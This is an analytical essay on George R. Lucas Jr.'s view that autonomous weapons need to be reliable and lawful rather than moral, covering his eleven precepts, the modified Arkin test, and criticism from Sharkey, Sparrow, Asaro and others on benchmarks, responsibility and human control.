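# George R. Lucas Jr. on Autonomous Weapons as an Engineering Problem: Reception and Criticism

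## Lucas's claim that weapons must be reliable, not moral

George R. Lucas Jr. is a philosopher who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School, where he is now emeritus, according to *George Lucas*, his page at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). He earned a physics degree in 1971 and a doctorate in philosophy in 1978, according to Sandstrom's profile for *The Key Reporter*. In the early 2010s, Lucas argued that autonomous weapons need to be safe, reliable and lawful, but do not need to be moral.

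An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The roboticist Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if the database does not list it as friendly. Anyone who uses such a weapon in war must obey the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, and its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage sought. Armed forces add their own rules of engagement, orders on when and how their members may use force.

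### The dispute that Lucas entered

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build robots that would obey these rules better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin argues that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself and feels no fear or anger. He adds that it could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin mentions this as a suspected factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

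Arkin's design centered on an "ethical governor", software between the robot's decision-making and its weapons. It holds the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations in formal logic. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor checks that the shot would break no prohibition and that at least one obligation requires it. If either check fails, the governor blocks the shot. Otherwise, it looks for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. The design assumes that another system has already identified the target correctly, and Arkin lists target identification among the "daunting problems remaining".

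Noel Sharkey opposed the whole move toward autonomous weapons, first in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), which warned of breaches of distinction and proportionality, and then in the 2012 article, much of which is about vocabulary. Arkin's design included a "guilt" function, which Sharkey points out is a single number that rises with each violation people report to the machine and disables the weapon at a threshold. He compares it to a thermostat that a court might force a negligent care home owner to install to keep the residents warm, which nobody would call ethical. Sharkey also notes that soldiers' misconduct does not show that robots would behave better. This seems right, since Arkin's survey figures cover only soldiers.

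Sharkey also co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. In its *Mission Statement* (2009), ICRAC asked for a discussion that would consider a prohibition. A year later, most participants at an expert workshop in Berlin endorsed an arms control regime that would prohibit armed autonomous robots outright. By 2014 the committee wanted a binding treaty, as Sauer (2014) reported in *ICRAC's new mission statement*. The demand has since spread well beyond academics. Keaten's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* describes a renewed joint appeal to governments for bans and restrictions.

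### The argument, premise by premise

Lucas thought both camps were having the wrong argument. *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (Lucas 2013), an essay in the *Utah Law Review*, opens with a complaint about the word "ethics". Some people use it to mean their moral intuitions, others good outcomes, and others compliance with the law, so they misunderstand one another. Engineers and officers tend to associate the word with people who want to stop technology. Lucas proposes replacing most of this talk with what could be called an engineering approach, which puts the ethics into design specifications, tests and liability rules and leaves out moral reasoning by the machine.

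Lucas starts from the premise that machines have no beliefs, intentions or desires, so by definition they cannot commit war crimes, and it makes no sense to hold them accountable. Only people and organizations can be reckless or criminally negligent in designing, making or using a robot. Lucas believes that existing law already covers such conduct, though other writers disagree.

He then claims that people can express the legal and ethical requirements for a weapon as descriptions of how it must behave. He does not defend this claim at length, and makes it mostly through a rhetorical question, asking why people pose moral objections to unmanned systems instead of writing specifications "that incorporate the main ethical concerns."

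If the requirements describe behavior, engineers can test whether a weapon meets them. Lucas wants the military and its contractors to build to the standard if they can, and "otherwise to desist until they succeed". He does not predict that they will succeed, so someone who thinks that no robot will ever tell a farmer from a guerrilla can accept this condition and conclude that no one may deploy a robot where that skill is necessary.

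Lucas concludes from these premises that machine morality, the project of giving machines a working model of moral reasoning, is unnecessary for weapons. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he writes. He calls the project formidable and speculative rather than impossible.

Lucas's premise that machines lack beliefs and desires supports less of his argument than its position suggests. It removes one motive for building moral machines, the wish for a machine that could be held responsible for what it does. But some people also suspect that good judgment may be the only way to get good behavior in a place as confusing as a battlefield. The premise doesn't address that suspicion, so Lucas has only his claim about specifications to answer it.

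### What Lucas kept from Arkin

Lucas borrowed his standard of success from Arkin. He introduced an "Arkin test" in a 2011 article, "Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics". Under the modified version in the 2013 essay, a machine may replace people when it obeys the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as they do in similar circumstances. Lucas likens this to the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. He concedes that calling his own a test of robot "morality" is somewhat misleading, because it measures compliance with law, not moral judgment.

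Lucas dropped the moral psychology. Arkin's list of open problems includes a robot that would adjust its own constraints after a violation, through "reflective and affective processing", and Lucas wants no such robot. Otherwise their positions are closer than their slogans imply. Arkin also says that the primary goal is to enforce the law of armed conflict, and his governor is a set of constraints with a checking procedure. Apart from the label "ethical", it looks much like a system Lucas would commission.

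On this point Lucas is also close to Sharkey, who writes that under the law there is "no requirement for machines to be ethical or humane". They disagree about whether anyone can write the specification and meet it. Sharkey does not discuss Lucas's argument in the 2012 article, though he thanks Lucas for comments on a draft. He does criticize one sentence in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, which Marchant and Allenby wrote with colleagues including Arkin and Lucas. According to that sentence, designers can make robots without emotions that cloud their judgment. Sharkey objects that this implies robots would otherwise have such emotions.

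Lucas presented this position to a general audience at Santa Clara University on September 30, 2013, in a talk titled "Can a machine have a conscience?" Green, in *Robot Morality*, a summary for the university's ethics center, reports that Lucas answered with a definite "no", then asked what he considered a better question, whether engineers can design a robot to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality. His answer to that was "maybe". He told the audience that philosophers love borderline cases, while engineers start with what is easy. He said that ground fighting in Afghanistan was too hard for robots, so nobody should send them there, and that reconnaissance or guarding a zone that people may not enter suited them better.

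A second account of the evening, Viodi's *Robot Morality*, quotes Lucas as saying, "Machines don't care." He said they lack emotions, conscience and ambition, and need none of these to comply with the basic elements of law and morality. He advised setting aside the grander aims of artificial intelligence and said to "build something we know how to build". In Green's paraphrase, however, Lucas at one point dropped his own vocabulary and spoke more like Arkin, allowing that robots with sophisticated enough rules "might actually be more moral at war than humans". Lucas also told the audience that he did not want to give his Roomba a pistol, and that strong artificial intelligence would probably be unpredictable.

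### The eleven precepts

In the *Utah Law Review* essay Lucas turned the approach into a list. The model was soft law, meaning guidelines and professional norms that shape conduct without binding like a treaty, which Marchant and colleagues had recommended for military robots. In brief, the precepts are:

1. **Mission legality.** A lawful and justified mission stays so when only the technology changes, unless the weapon is illegal or *mala in se*, evil in itself whatever its results.
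2. **Unnecessary risk.** A state owes its own forces every possible reduction of risk on such a mission.
3. **Moral asymmetry.** It owes its adversaries no fairness or equality in technology.
4. **Greatest proportional compliance.** Forces must use the available means that promise the closest compliance with the law and the rules of engagement.
5. **The modified Arkin test.** A machine that complies as reliably as people may replace them, and must do so if it also lowers their risk and improves compliance.
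6. **Nondelegation.** People may not leave the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight, or give up accountability for it.
7. **Due care.** Developers must follow precepts 1 to 5 and test rigorously; if they do so in good faith, their work is permissible.
8. **Product liability.** Errors that occur despite due care fall under product liability law, with full compensation.
9. **Criminal negligence.** Willful disregard of the precepts, including faked tests, exposes those responsible to prosecution, even for war crimes.
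10. **Benchmarking.** Testers must set numerical benchmarks of human performance in advance, and the machine must meet or exceed them.
11. **Orientation.** Everyone involved must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts and sign a copy.

Lucas offered these precepts as "the emerging consensus" on autonomous weapons, and asked readers whether he had stated them correctly, how widely they were held, and what was missing. The list reads better as a proposal, since the phrase overstates how much agreement existed in 2013. Lucas does credit the nondelegation precept to Asaro, so at least one precept came from the opposing side. But ICRAC's Berlin text had called it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force at all, and nobody who signed it could accept a precept under which using such machines is sometimes a duty.

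The precept of nondelegation is also hard to reconcile with the rest. It requires human oversight of the decision to attack, but an autonomous weapon by definition attacks without further action by a person. The two are compatible if an officer who watches, ready to switch the weapon off, counts as overseeing the decision, but not if oversight means approving each attack. Lucas does not say which he means.

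### Writing ethics as a specification

In "Engineering, Ethics, and Industry", a 2013 chapter in a collection on drones edited by the philosopher Bradley Strawser, Lucas wrote that morality and legality are "a property, and the responsibility, of the system as a whole", and not of its machine parts alone. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the Blog of the APA, uses this line to support the view that machines can malfunction but cannot commit crimes. *Drones in the Crosshairs* (2013), a review of the collection, cites a passage in which Lucas calls it "professionally inexcusable" for military robotics engineers to stay ignorant of research on these questions. That remark is consistent with his claim that talk of ethics is "largely irrelevant" to unmanned systems if ethics is a duty of the profession and not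 a feature of the product.

The other work, a law review article titled *Automated warfare*, shows what a specification might look like, using an unmanned underwater vehicle that tracks a foreign submarine to the edge of prohibited waters. A human commander's standing orders would be to contact headquarters for clearance or else break off, and engineers can program the vehicle to do the same. The approach is persuasive for such missions, which Lucas calls "highly scripted", because the navy already had orders for human commanders to follow.

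Critics mostly attack Lucas's extension of this argument to weapons in general, which works only if a specification can cover all the relevant ethical concerns. Lucas referred to the "main" ones, but his conclusion requires all of them, because a machine without judgment will not make up for anything the specification omits. The objection is weaker under his precepts, because people decide whether the mission is justified and the specification only has to cover the machine's conduct within it.

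Even that may be impossible to specify in full. Sharkey argues that a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can state completely, but that nobody has a definition of "civilian" fit for the purpose. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol to it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The Harpy can recognize a radar signal, but it would dive on a radar that someone had put on top of a school just as it would on one belonging to an air defense battery. Sharkey also distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy one is limiting the harm from a strike, since software can already help to choose a bomb that would kill 50 children at a school near the target instead of all 200. The hard one is judging whether to strike there at all, for which no one has a formula. Sharkey does not direct these arguments at Lucas,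 but they apply more directly to him than to Arkin, who hoped to put something like judgment into the machine.

The point about definitions is dated, because engineers now usually train recognition software on examples instead of writing out what a civilian is. But Lucas's difficulty still arises in testing, where someone has to mark the machine's answers right or wrong. Examiners might agree in most cases about distinction, but they might not about proportionality, which Sharkey calls qualitative and subjective. If they disagreed, a benchmark would reflect the opinion of whoever set it.

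Strawser, whose earlier work supplied Lucas's precept on unnecessary risk, later argued with co-authors that no list of rules can capture ethical behavior. Riesen presents this as an objection to autonomous weapons in general, not to Lucas. Riesen replies that people can make the moral judgments ahead of time, such as what counts as surrender or how much collateral damage is acceptable in a given setting, and that experiments must determine whether a machine can carry them out reliably. Experiments can test the machine's reliability, but they cannot show that its designers foresaw enough of the situations it will meet or judged them correctly.

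## Whether performing as well as a human soldier is enough

Lucas judged autonomous weapons against the people they would replace. Under the modified Arkin test, the fifth precept of his 2013 essay, a machine satisfies the law and morality of armed conflict if it can be shown to comply with the relevant laws and rules of engagement "as (or even more) reliably and consistently as human agents under similar circumstances." Armed forces may then use it alongside people or in their place. Precept 10 adds that testers must set the human benchmarks in advance, for the conditions in which they expect to use the weapon. Lucas also wanted procurement officials to write these benchmarks into federal contracts. Setting them early stops a contractor from choosing the most favorable comparison after seeing the results.

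A machine that performs only as well as human soldiers is permissible to use, but not required. Lucas holds that using it becomes "morally required" when it promises both less risk to one's own people and better compliance than theirs. He derives this from his precepts on unnecessary risk and greatest proportional compliance, since sending a soldier instead would breach both.

Lucas could have made a stronger claim, since the duty to reduce risk seems by itself to favor a machine that keeps soldiers out of danger, even if it is only as lawful as they are. Riesen goes that far in his essay on the Blog of the APA, arguing that states have an obligation to deploy autonomous weapons that match the average performance of human-controlled systems such as drones. Drone pilots in Nevada are already physically safe, so he extends the duty to cover psychological harm and the burden of guilt. He presents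 the obligation as a strong reason to deploy these weapons, but one that other considerations might outweigh.

Riesen specifies the average, whereas Lucas writes only of "human agents". The difference matters because an army's average includes its panicked and vicious members, so a machine could match it and still do worse than a disciplined unit. Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), which presents the thinking of the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, describes a much stricter "ethical Turing Test". To pass, a robot would have to behave indistinguishably from its "morally ideal human counterpart". That proposal predates Lucas's precepts and is not a response to them, but it shows how much the strictness of the standard depends on which human the machine is compared with.

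The human error rate would also be hard to find. The US Army survey that Arkin cites recorded attitudes and reported mistreatment, not how often soldiers on a given task mistake a civilian for a fighter. Without that rate, nobody can apply Precept 10. In *Beyond the Ban*, the legal scholars Trabucco and Heller divide writers on the subject into "techno-pessimists", who insist that these weapons will never be able to comply with the law, and "techno-optimists", who expect them to comply and to make war less violent. Lucas's test does not depend on either camp being right, because a weapon that fails the benchmark is kept out of service.

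### Sparrow's demand for perfect compliance

Some critics would reject the benchmark even if testers could measure it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016), a philosopher at Monash University and one of ICRAC's founders, calls comparison with real soldiers "arguably entirely the wrong standard". He imagines a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants. The soldier could not excuse this by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Because soldiers can always refrain from targeting civilians, he argues, it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance from them, even though they seldom achieve it. If civilians are owed perfect compliance, a machine that outperforms ordinary soldiers may still fall short.

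Sparrow concludes that a commander who sends out a machine likely to break the rules of distinction and proportionality can defend the decision only if nothing matters except how many civilians die. That defense is a form of consequentialism, the view that results alone make actions right or wrong. Much just war thinking rejects this view, holding that civilians have a right not to be attacked even if fewer would die overall.

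Sparrow states the demand for perfection cautiously ("it might be argued") and does not hold to it throughout. He accepts that machines could identify targets very reliably in air-to-air combat, anti-submarine warfare and other settings with few civilians. If the risk of error there is low, he allows, worries about targeting probably would not make the weapons unethical, which is a weaker standard than perfection. His example also concerns deliberate and negligent killing, and a careful soldier can avoid both and still kill a civilian by honest mistake. His disagreement with Lucas is therefore over whether releasing a weapon with a known error rate is more like negligence or more like an honest mistake.

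Sparrow directs this argument at Arkin, whose standard, as Schieman notes in the journal *Existenz*, is improvement on soldiers' conduct, not perfection. Lucas appears only in two endnotes. In endnote 49, Sparrow credits the argument largely to remarks that Daniel Brunstetter made at a 2013 conference, and adds that Lucas later pointed out that he had "rehearsed this argument" in a 2011 paper. Endnote 50, attached to the claim that people should comply perfectly even if they seldom do, cites the same paper, which appeared in *Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics*.

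Lucas introduced the Arkin test in this same article, so he apparently presented both the test and a leading objection to it there. The evidence that he made the argument is Sparrow's report. "Rehearsed" could mean that Lucas endorsed the argument or that he stated it in order to answer it, and Sparrow does not explain how Lucas reconciled it with the test.

Lucas's 2013 essay allows for a reconciliation, though he does not spell it out there. Only someone who makes choices can owe perfect compliance, and Lucas thinks machines make none. Designers and commanders would then be required never to be negligent, while the machine would be allowed a certain failure rate, as brakes and bridges are. Arkin may have a similar idea in mind when he cites the military ethicist Martin Cook's remark that people's regular failure to meet a moral standard does not refute the standard. Arkin then immediately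 asks whether robots could do as well as soldiers or better. But this division of responsibility works only if a person can release an imperfect weapon without negligence, which is the point in dispute.

### Risk to each civilian

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that a person can defend judging autonomous weapons by comparison with human soldiers without being a consequentialist. They were answering Sparrow's earlier writings and do not cite Lucas, but their argument supplies the defense of a comparative standard that his essay lacks.

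They assume that anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. To show what this involves, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. A government can choose among several policies:

| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
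| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before, for the benefit of others. Those people have a legitimate complaint even though fewer people die overall. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to G because the attacking country's soldiers escape the risk entirely and civilians on the other side face less of it than they would from an all-human army. An egalitarian would prefer H, which spreads the same number of deaths evenly, but no weapon makes that possible.

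On this view a comparative standard is acceptable if the weapons expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would and that risk is as low as technology allows. Lucas's test is laxer on both points, because a machine passes if it merely equals soldiers, even if its makers could have halved its errors. His precept on the closest available compliance narrows the difference, but it applies to the choice among existing weapons and does not oblige anyone to build a better one.

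The argument rests on what each civilian gains, so it does not require adding the gains together, the step Sparrow objects to.

But it holds only where the risk falls for each person, and an overall compliance rate can conceal a policy F. Sparrow points out that a machine would have to tell someone with an assault rifle from someone with a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Suppose a weapon makes half as many errors as soldiers, but nearly all of them against people carrying pipes. Plumbers might then be in more danger, even though civilians as a whole would be safer. The weapon would pass the modified Arkin test unless testers set separate benchmarks for such groups.

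The baseline is also open to challenge. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers still gain if it makes drowning less likely overall. An attacking army, unlike a flood, chooses to attack. Sparrow makes a related point in response to the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He argues that such consent is in many ways coerced, because it amounts to choosing between two threats. Simpson and Müller do not rely on actual consent, but an army with no right to attack cannot justify one danger by citing the worse one it would otherwise have created. This objection has less force against Lucas, because his precepts apply only to missions that are already lawful and justified.

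### Who answers when a weapon fails

Any permitted failure rate above zero means some civilians will die even when everyone follows the rules. Lucas deals with these deaths in Precepts 7 to 9, on due care, product liability and criminal negligence. Developers who test rigorously and in good faith have done nothing wrong, but product liability law still entitles victims to compensation for errors that people might "reasonably and randomly" expect. Culpable ignorance of the precepts is as criminal as willful disregard, and offenders could face the International Criminal Court, or even the death penalty in countries that have it. These three precepts concern the people who design and make weapons. For commanders, Lucas relies on existing law and on the precept that operators may not give up accountability for an attack.

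Sparrow had argued in 2007 that sometimes no one could fairly be held responsible for a machine's killings, a problem now known as the responsibility gap. In his example, which Simpson and Müller quote, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signaled that they want to surrender. The designers built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict. The commander gave no such order and resembles an officer whose subordinate disobeys. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon likely to cause such deaths, because just war requires someone to be responsible for them.

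Simpson and Müller reply with the example of child soldiers. Children may be too immature to bear full responsibility, but that does not excuse Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed them. Whoever gives a weapon to an agent that is not competent to use it is responsible for what follows. Lucas had been equally dismissive of the objection. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who wanted a ban, wrote in IEET's *Terminating the Terminator* that it was "highly speculative" that machines would ever make more moral choices than soldiers. Lucas replied to Wallach by name in a footnote, saying that the case for a ban rested on the "largely discredited" objection that machines cannot be held accountable. Lucas agrees that they cannot, so he must mean that this is not a reason for a ban as long as people can be held accountable. By 2016 Sparrow himself conceded that the responsibility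 gap depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some weapons then in development would probably have no agency at all.

Simpson and Müller do think a different gap remains, a gap in blame. They explain it using the tolerance level, which is the rate of failure that a standard permits in an engineered system. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, and building for such floods would have wasted money needed elsewhere, perhaps nobody is to blame.

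The same reasoning applies to a weapon. Suppose that soldiers guarding a border attack three civilians for every 100 combatants, and that a regulator permits an autonomous weapon to attack one. The weapon attacks 1,000 combatants and eight civilians, two fewer than the permitted ten. If its makers tested it honestly and its commanders kept it to the border, no one deserves blame for the eight, though Lucas would still require compensation. Now suppose that the weapon attacks 40 civilians instead. Chance would almost never produce so many, so investigators should look for a culprit. The makers may have faked the tests, or a commander may have sent the weapon into a market town. If it had attacked 25, it would have broken the regulator's rule but passed Lucas's test, because soldiers would have attacked 30. (Simpson and Müller word this the other way round. They define the tolerance level as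 the reliability required, and call the blameless deaths the ones "outside" it.)

A single death does not show whether the weapon fails too often. Simpson and Müller make this point with the malaria drug mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. One patient's reaction cannot show whether the drug causes them too often. If the weapon killed a child, the family would have to wait for the statistics to learn whether anyone had done wrong, but they could claim compensation without proving fault. Lucas's scheme thus resembles strict liability for compensation with a more forgiving standard for blame, which Simpson and Müller's account allows. Lucas does not say in which court a foreign family would sue.

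His precepts also do not cover a hidden flaw that honest, thorough testers missed, such as one that causes the weapon to attack every ambulance of a certain model. The precept on product liability does not apply because the error is not random, nor does the one on criminal negligence, because nobody was culpably ignorant.

Riesen argues that autonomous weapons inherit their goals from people, so they can only malfunction or make mistakes. He uses Lucas's remark that morality and legality belong to the system as a whole to treat a wrongful killing as a failure within a larger system whose human members can be guilty. He then draws on Simpson and Müller to distribute the guilt among operators, contractors and the bodies that set tolerance levels.

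Riesen welcomes spreading guilt this way because he thinks that blame, like pain, is worse when one person bears a lot than when many bear a little. Lucas's remark does not commit him to that view. Riesen concedes that diffuse responsibility might make drone pilots careless, but says it cannot affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. Diffuse responsibility could still affect the engineers who test the weapon and the officers who decide where to send it.

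### Reliability of people and weapon together

"Malfunction" is also the wrong word for some wrongful killings. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their field of search. Most cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires such a missile where both are present and it destroys the civilian one, it has worked as designed. Wood calls this predictable misbehavior and blames the user.

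Wood argues more broadly that no weapon has a single reliability score. How often a rifle jams depends on whether a soldier carries it in a temperate forest, a swamp or a sandy desert. It also depends on the soldier, since a trained marine will keep sand out of the mechanism and clear whatever gets in. An autonomous weapon likewise needs people to maintain it, fix its software, arm it and respond to enemy jamming, and their skill affects how well it performs. Wood concludes that testers should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. He adds that they cannot directly compare a machine's reliability with a person's, and should instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones.

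Wood does not discuss Lucas, but his argument bears on the modified Arkin test, which compares an "artifact" with "human agents". Precept 10 accounts for the setting by requiring testers to establish benchmarks for the conditions of anticipated use, but it does not mention the crew. This is odd given Lucas's own remark about the system as a whole. His remark concerns morality and legality, while Wood's point concerns what a test can measure, but if lawful conduct belongs to people and machine together, a test of it should include the people. A weapon that passed with its manufacturer's engineers at hand might fail with a tired crew in a sandstorm, so any approval based on the test would have to specify the crew's training as well as the terrain.

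## Whether a machine can know when to ask a human

Users of an autonomous weapon have little to do after launch, so their skill matters little from then on. Many opponents of such weapons therefore demand meaningful human control, which means that people keep enough knowledge, time and authority to judge attacks. Nobody has settled how much is enough. Lucas wrote much more about reliability than about control, so he can seem to have set this demand aside.

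According to *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, the campaign against autonomous weapons first called for a ban and later apparently moved toward requesting meaningful human control. The change was smaller than it looks, since some of the campaigners' early moral arguments already supported very strict versions of such control. Governments have agreed on something looser. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that states in the United Nations talks agreed in 2019 that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Those states had still not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

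### What Precept 6 allows

Precept 6 of Lucas's 2013 essay, on nondelegation, forbids leaving a lethal decision "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight." This is a rule about control, though the essay does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". A footnote credits the principle to Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, but mistakenly calls him "Robert".

Asaro had asked for much more in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He argued that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority, or even the capability, to start using lethal force independently of a human judgment that doing so is morally and legally legitimate. He wanted a human to make that judgment "in each and every case." He was not answering Lucas, whose precepts came a year later, but he does cite the governance article that Lucas wrote with Marchant and others, listing it among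 works by people who think a ban might be premature, unnecessary or even immoral.

Suppose a commander sends an armed vehicle to patrol a strait for a week, with orders to attack any submarine whose sound matches one on a list. The commander approved the list, reads the vehicle's reports and can recall the vehicle. If it attacks a submarine, Precept 6 seems to allow the attack, because the machine did not "solely" make the decision and a person was overseeing it. Asaro's rule does not allow it, because no person judged that particular attack.

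Asaro also wants the person making the judgment to have time to deliberate, suitable training and adequate information. He warns that someone who merely presses a button to approve a list of targets may be no better than an automaton. Lucas sets no such conditions, and the only preparation his precepts require of operators is the eight-hour seminar.

Lucas could not have adopted Asaro's rule without giving up much of his own scheme, because the modified Arkin test permits machines to replace people in a way that is impossible if a human must decide on every attack. Lucas does require some human control, but so little that a commander could meet the requirement while knowing very little about any given attack.

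### A vehicle that refers decisions to command

Lucas helped design a system that gives a better idea of the oversight he had in mind. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman et al., 2013) describes control software for unmanned vehicles at sea, mainly underwater ones. Lucas wrote it with Donald Brutzman, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee, all of the Naval Postgraduate School.

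The software has three layers, modeled on the crew of a submarine. The Execution Level works the rudders, diving planes and engine, as enlisted sailors do. Like the officers on watch, the Tactical Level keeps the vehicle on course, avoids obstacles by sonar, carries out searches and maintains a model of the surroundings. The Strategic Level corresponds to the commanding officer, but it doesn't track position or continuous time. It picks the next goal by pure logic, using only the Tactical Level's report that the current goal has succeeded, has failed, or can no longer be pursued without violating an ethical constraint.

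The mission orders form a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. In the paper's main example, the vehicle first searches area A. If the search succeeds, it takes a sample there, and if the search fails, it goes straight to area B. If it cannot get the sample, it goes to the recovery point. After searching area B, whatever the result, it meets a second vehicle in area C and then goes to the recovery point.

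These orders allow only nine sequences of success and failure on the way to the recovery point, so a person can try every one before launch. The tester plays the part of the Tactical Level. The program announces a goal, the tester types whether it succeeded, and the program proceeds accordingly. Brutzman and colleagues say such exhaustive testing is possible as long as the mission has no loops and is reasonably simple.

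After the tests, a senior mission specialist approves the orders, and robot specialists translate them for the vehicle. The authors call it a moral imperative that human operators be legally accountable in high-risk environments. They think the senior specialist can reasonably accept accountability for errors in the orders, which any mission specialist can read without knowing how to program.

The designers add ethics by attaching constraints to the goals. For example, the vehicle might have to confirm before and during a task that it is outside a hazardous area. If it cannot, the software counts the task as failed and follows whatever branch the orders provide for failure. Arkin's ethical governor also checks actions against prohibitions, but it checks each shot, while this design puts the constraints into orders that a commander reads in advance.

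The paper's example of a hard case is a version of the one in Lucas's law review article. An unmanned vehicle is following an enemy submarine, which tries to escape by illegally entering an underwater marine preserve. A constraint bars the vehicle from entering too. Its Tactical Level compares its position with the boundary and reports that it cannot continue the pursuit without a violation. The Strategic Level then either aborts the mission and sends the vehicle home or "flags" the decision for command. If command approves the pursuit, a person has taken responsibility for it. The vehicle can do all this without understanding why people protect marine life, because it only needs the location of the boundary.

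### Sparrow's objections to asking for permission

Sparrow cites this paper as an example of the proposal that a weapon should contact an operator when its programming cannot resolve a situation. He does not name Lucas in this discussion, but his objections apply directly to the design Lucas helped propose.

Sparrow objects that a weapon that has to "phone home" gives up much of what makes autonomy useful. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they can decide faster than people and work where communication is difficult. Elsewhere in the article, he notes that submarines must maintain a communications blackout before and during combat to avoid detection. A vehicle that stopped at the edge of the preserve to transmit a question might reveal itself or lose the submarine while it waited. He concedes in an endnote that such a system would still have some military value, since one operator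 could oversee several vehicles and each would need less bandwidth.

Lucas can accept the drawback this objection identifies. The vehicle can also abort without sending a message. An enemy who learned of the rule could then escape by steering into the nearest preserve, but could escape a human captain with the same orders in the same way.

Sparrow's more serious objection is that recognizing that an ethical question is difficult takes the same kind of deliberation as answering it. If people cannot trust a machine's moral judgments, they cannot trust it to notice which of those judgments are unreliable.

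This seems too strong as a general claim. A trainee pharmacist can learn to call a supervisor about any dose above a certain limit without being able to say whether the dose is safe. The marine preserve works in the same way, because someone has already replaced the difficult question with an easy one about a boundary. But such rules only cover cases that someone foresaw and could mark in advance. Sparrow gives the example of a warship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. It is no longer a threat, and he denies that it is a legitimate target, yet on radar or in infrared it may look like any other warship. The vehicle would cross no boundary, so nothing would trigger a request to a human.

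Designers could avoid this problem by making the vehicle ask a human before every attack, so it never had to pick out the hard cases. But that would be Asaro's rule, and it would again mean the full loss of speed and radio silence. A vehicle that asks less often depends more on its own ability to tell which cases need a person.

### What the tests leave out

Even where a boundary exists, the vehicle has to detect that it has reached it. In the 2013 paper, this is the job of the Tactical Level, whose model of the surroundings first shows a violation. In the exhaustive test, however, a person types in the Tactical Level's answers. The test can therefore prove that the vehicle will turn back if the Tactical Level reports the preserve ahead, but not that the Tactical Level will report it.

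Besides this test, Brutzman and colleagues ran the mission in a simulator with working tactical and execution software, and they recommended detailed simulation before trials at sea. Simulation is a better check, though a simulated sea contains only what its programmers included. The gap also affects accountability. The specialist who approves the mission is responsible for errors in the orders. A misread sonar signal is not such an error, so it would fall under Lucas's rules on liability.

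The design also requires every constraint to be a yes-or-no question that someone or something can answer, such as whether the vehicle is inside the preserve. Whether an attack is proportionate may not be such a question, and the authors describe the considerations behind proportionality as "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable." They cannot leave the problem for later, because their mission vocabulary includes "Attack" as a goal, along with "Search" and "Patrol".

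### Semi-autonomy and restricted settings

The paper anticipated part of this criticism. It says that its approach does not aim at full autonomy and that "semi-autonomous" is the more accurate term under the US Defense Department's 2012 guidance. Sparrow agrees, citing the paper when he writes that a weapon that relies on human supervision to attack in complex environments is semi-autonomous at most.

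The label does not fit every mission the design allows. The rule requires the vehicle to refer a decision to command when it recognizes a restriction, but not every time it is about to fire. If the approved orders included an attack and no constraint applied, the vehicle could carry out the attack without further human action, which would make it an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. Precept 6 would probably allow this because a person approved the orders, but Asaro's rule would forbid it.

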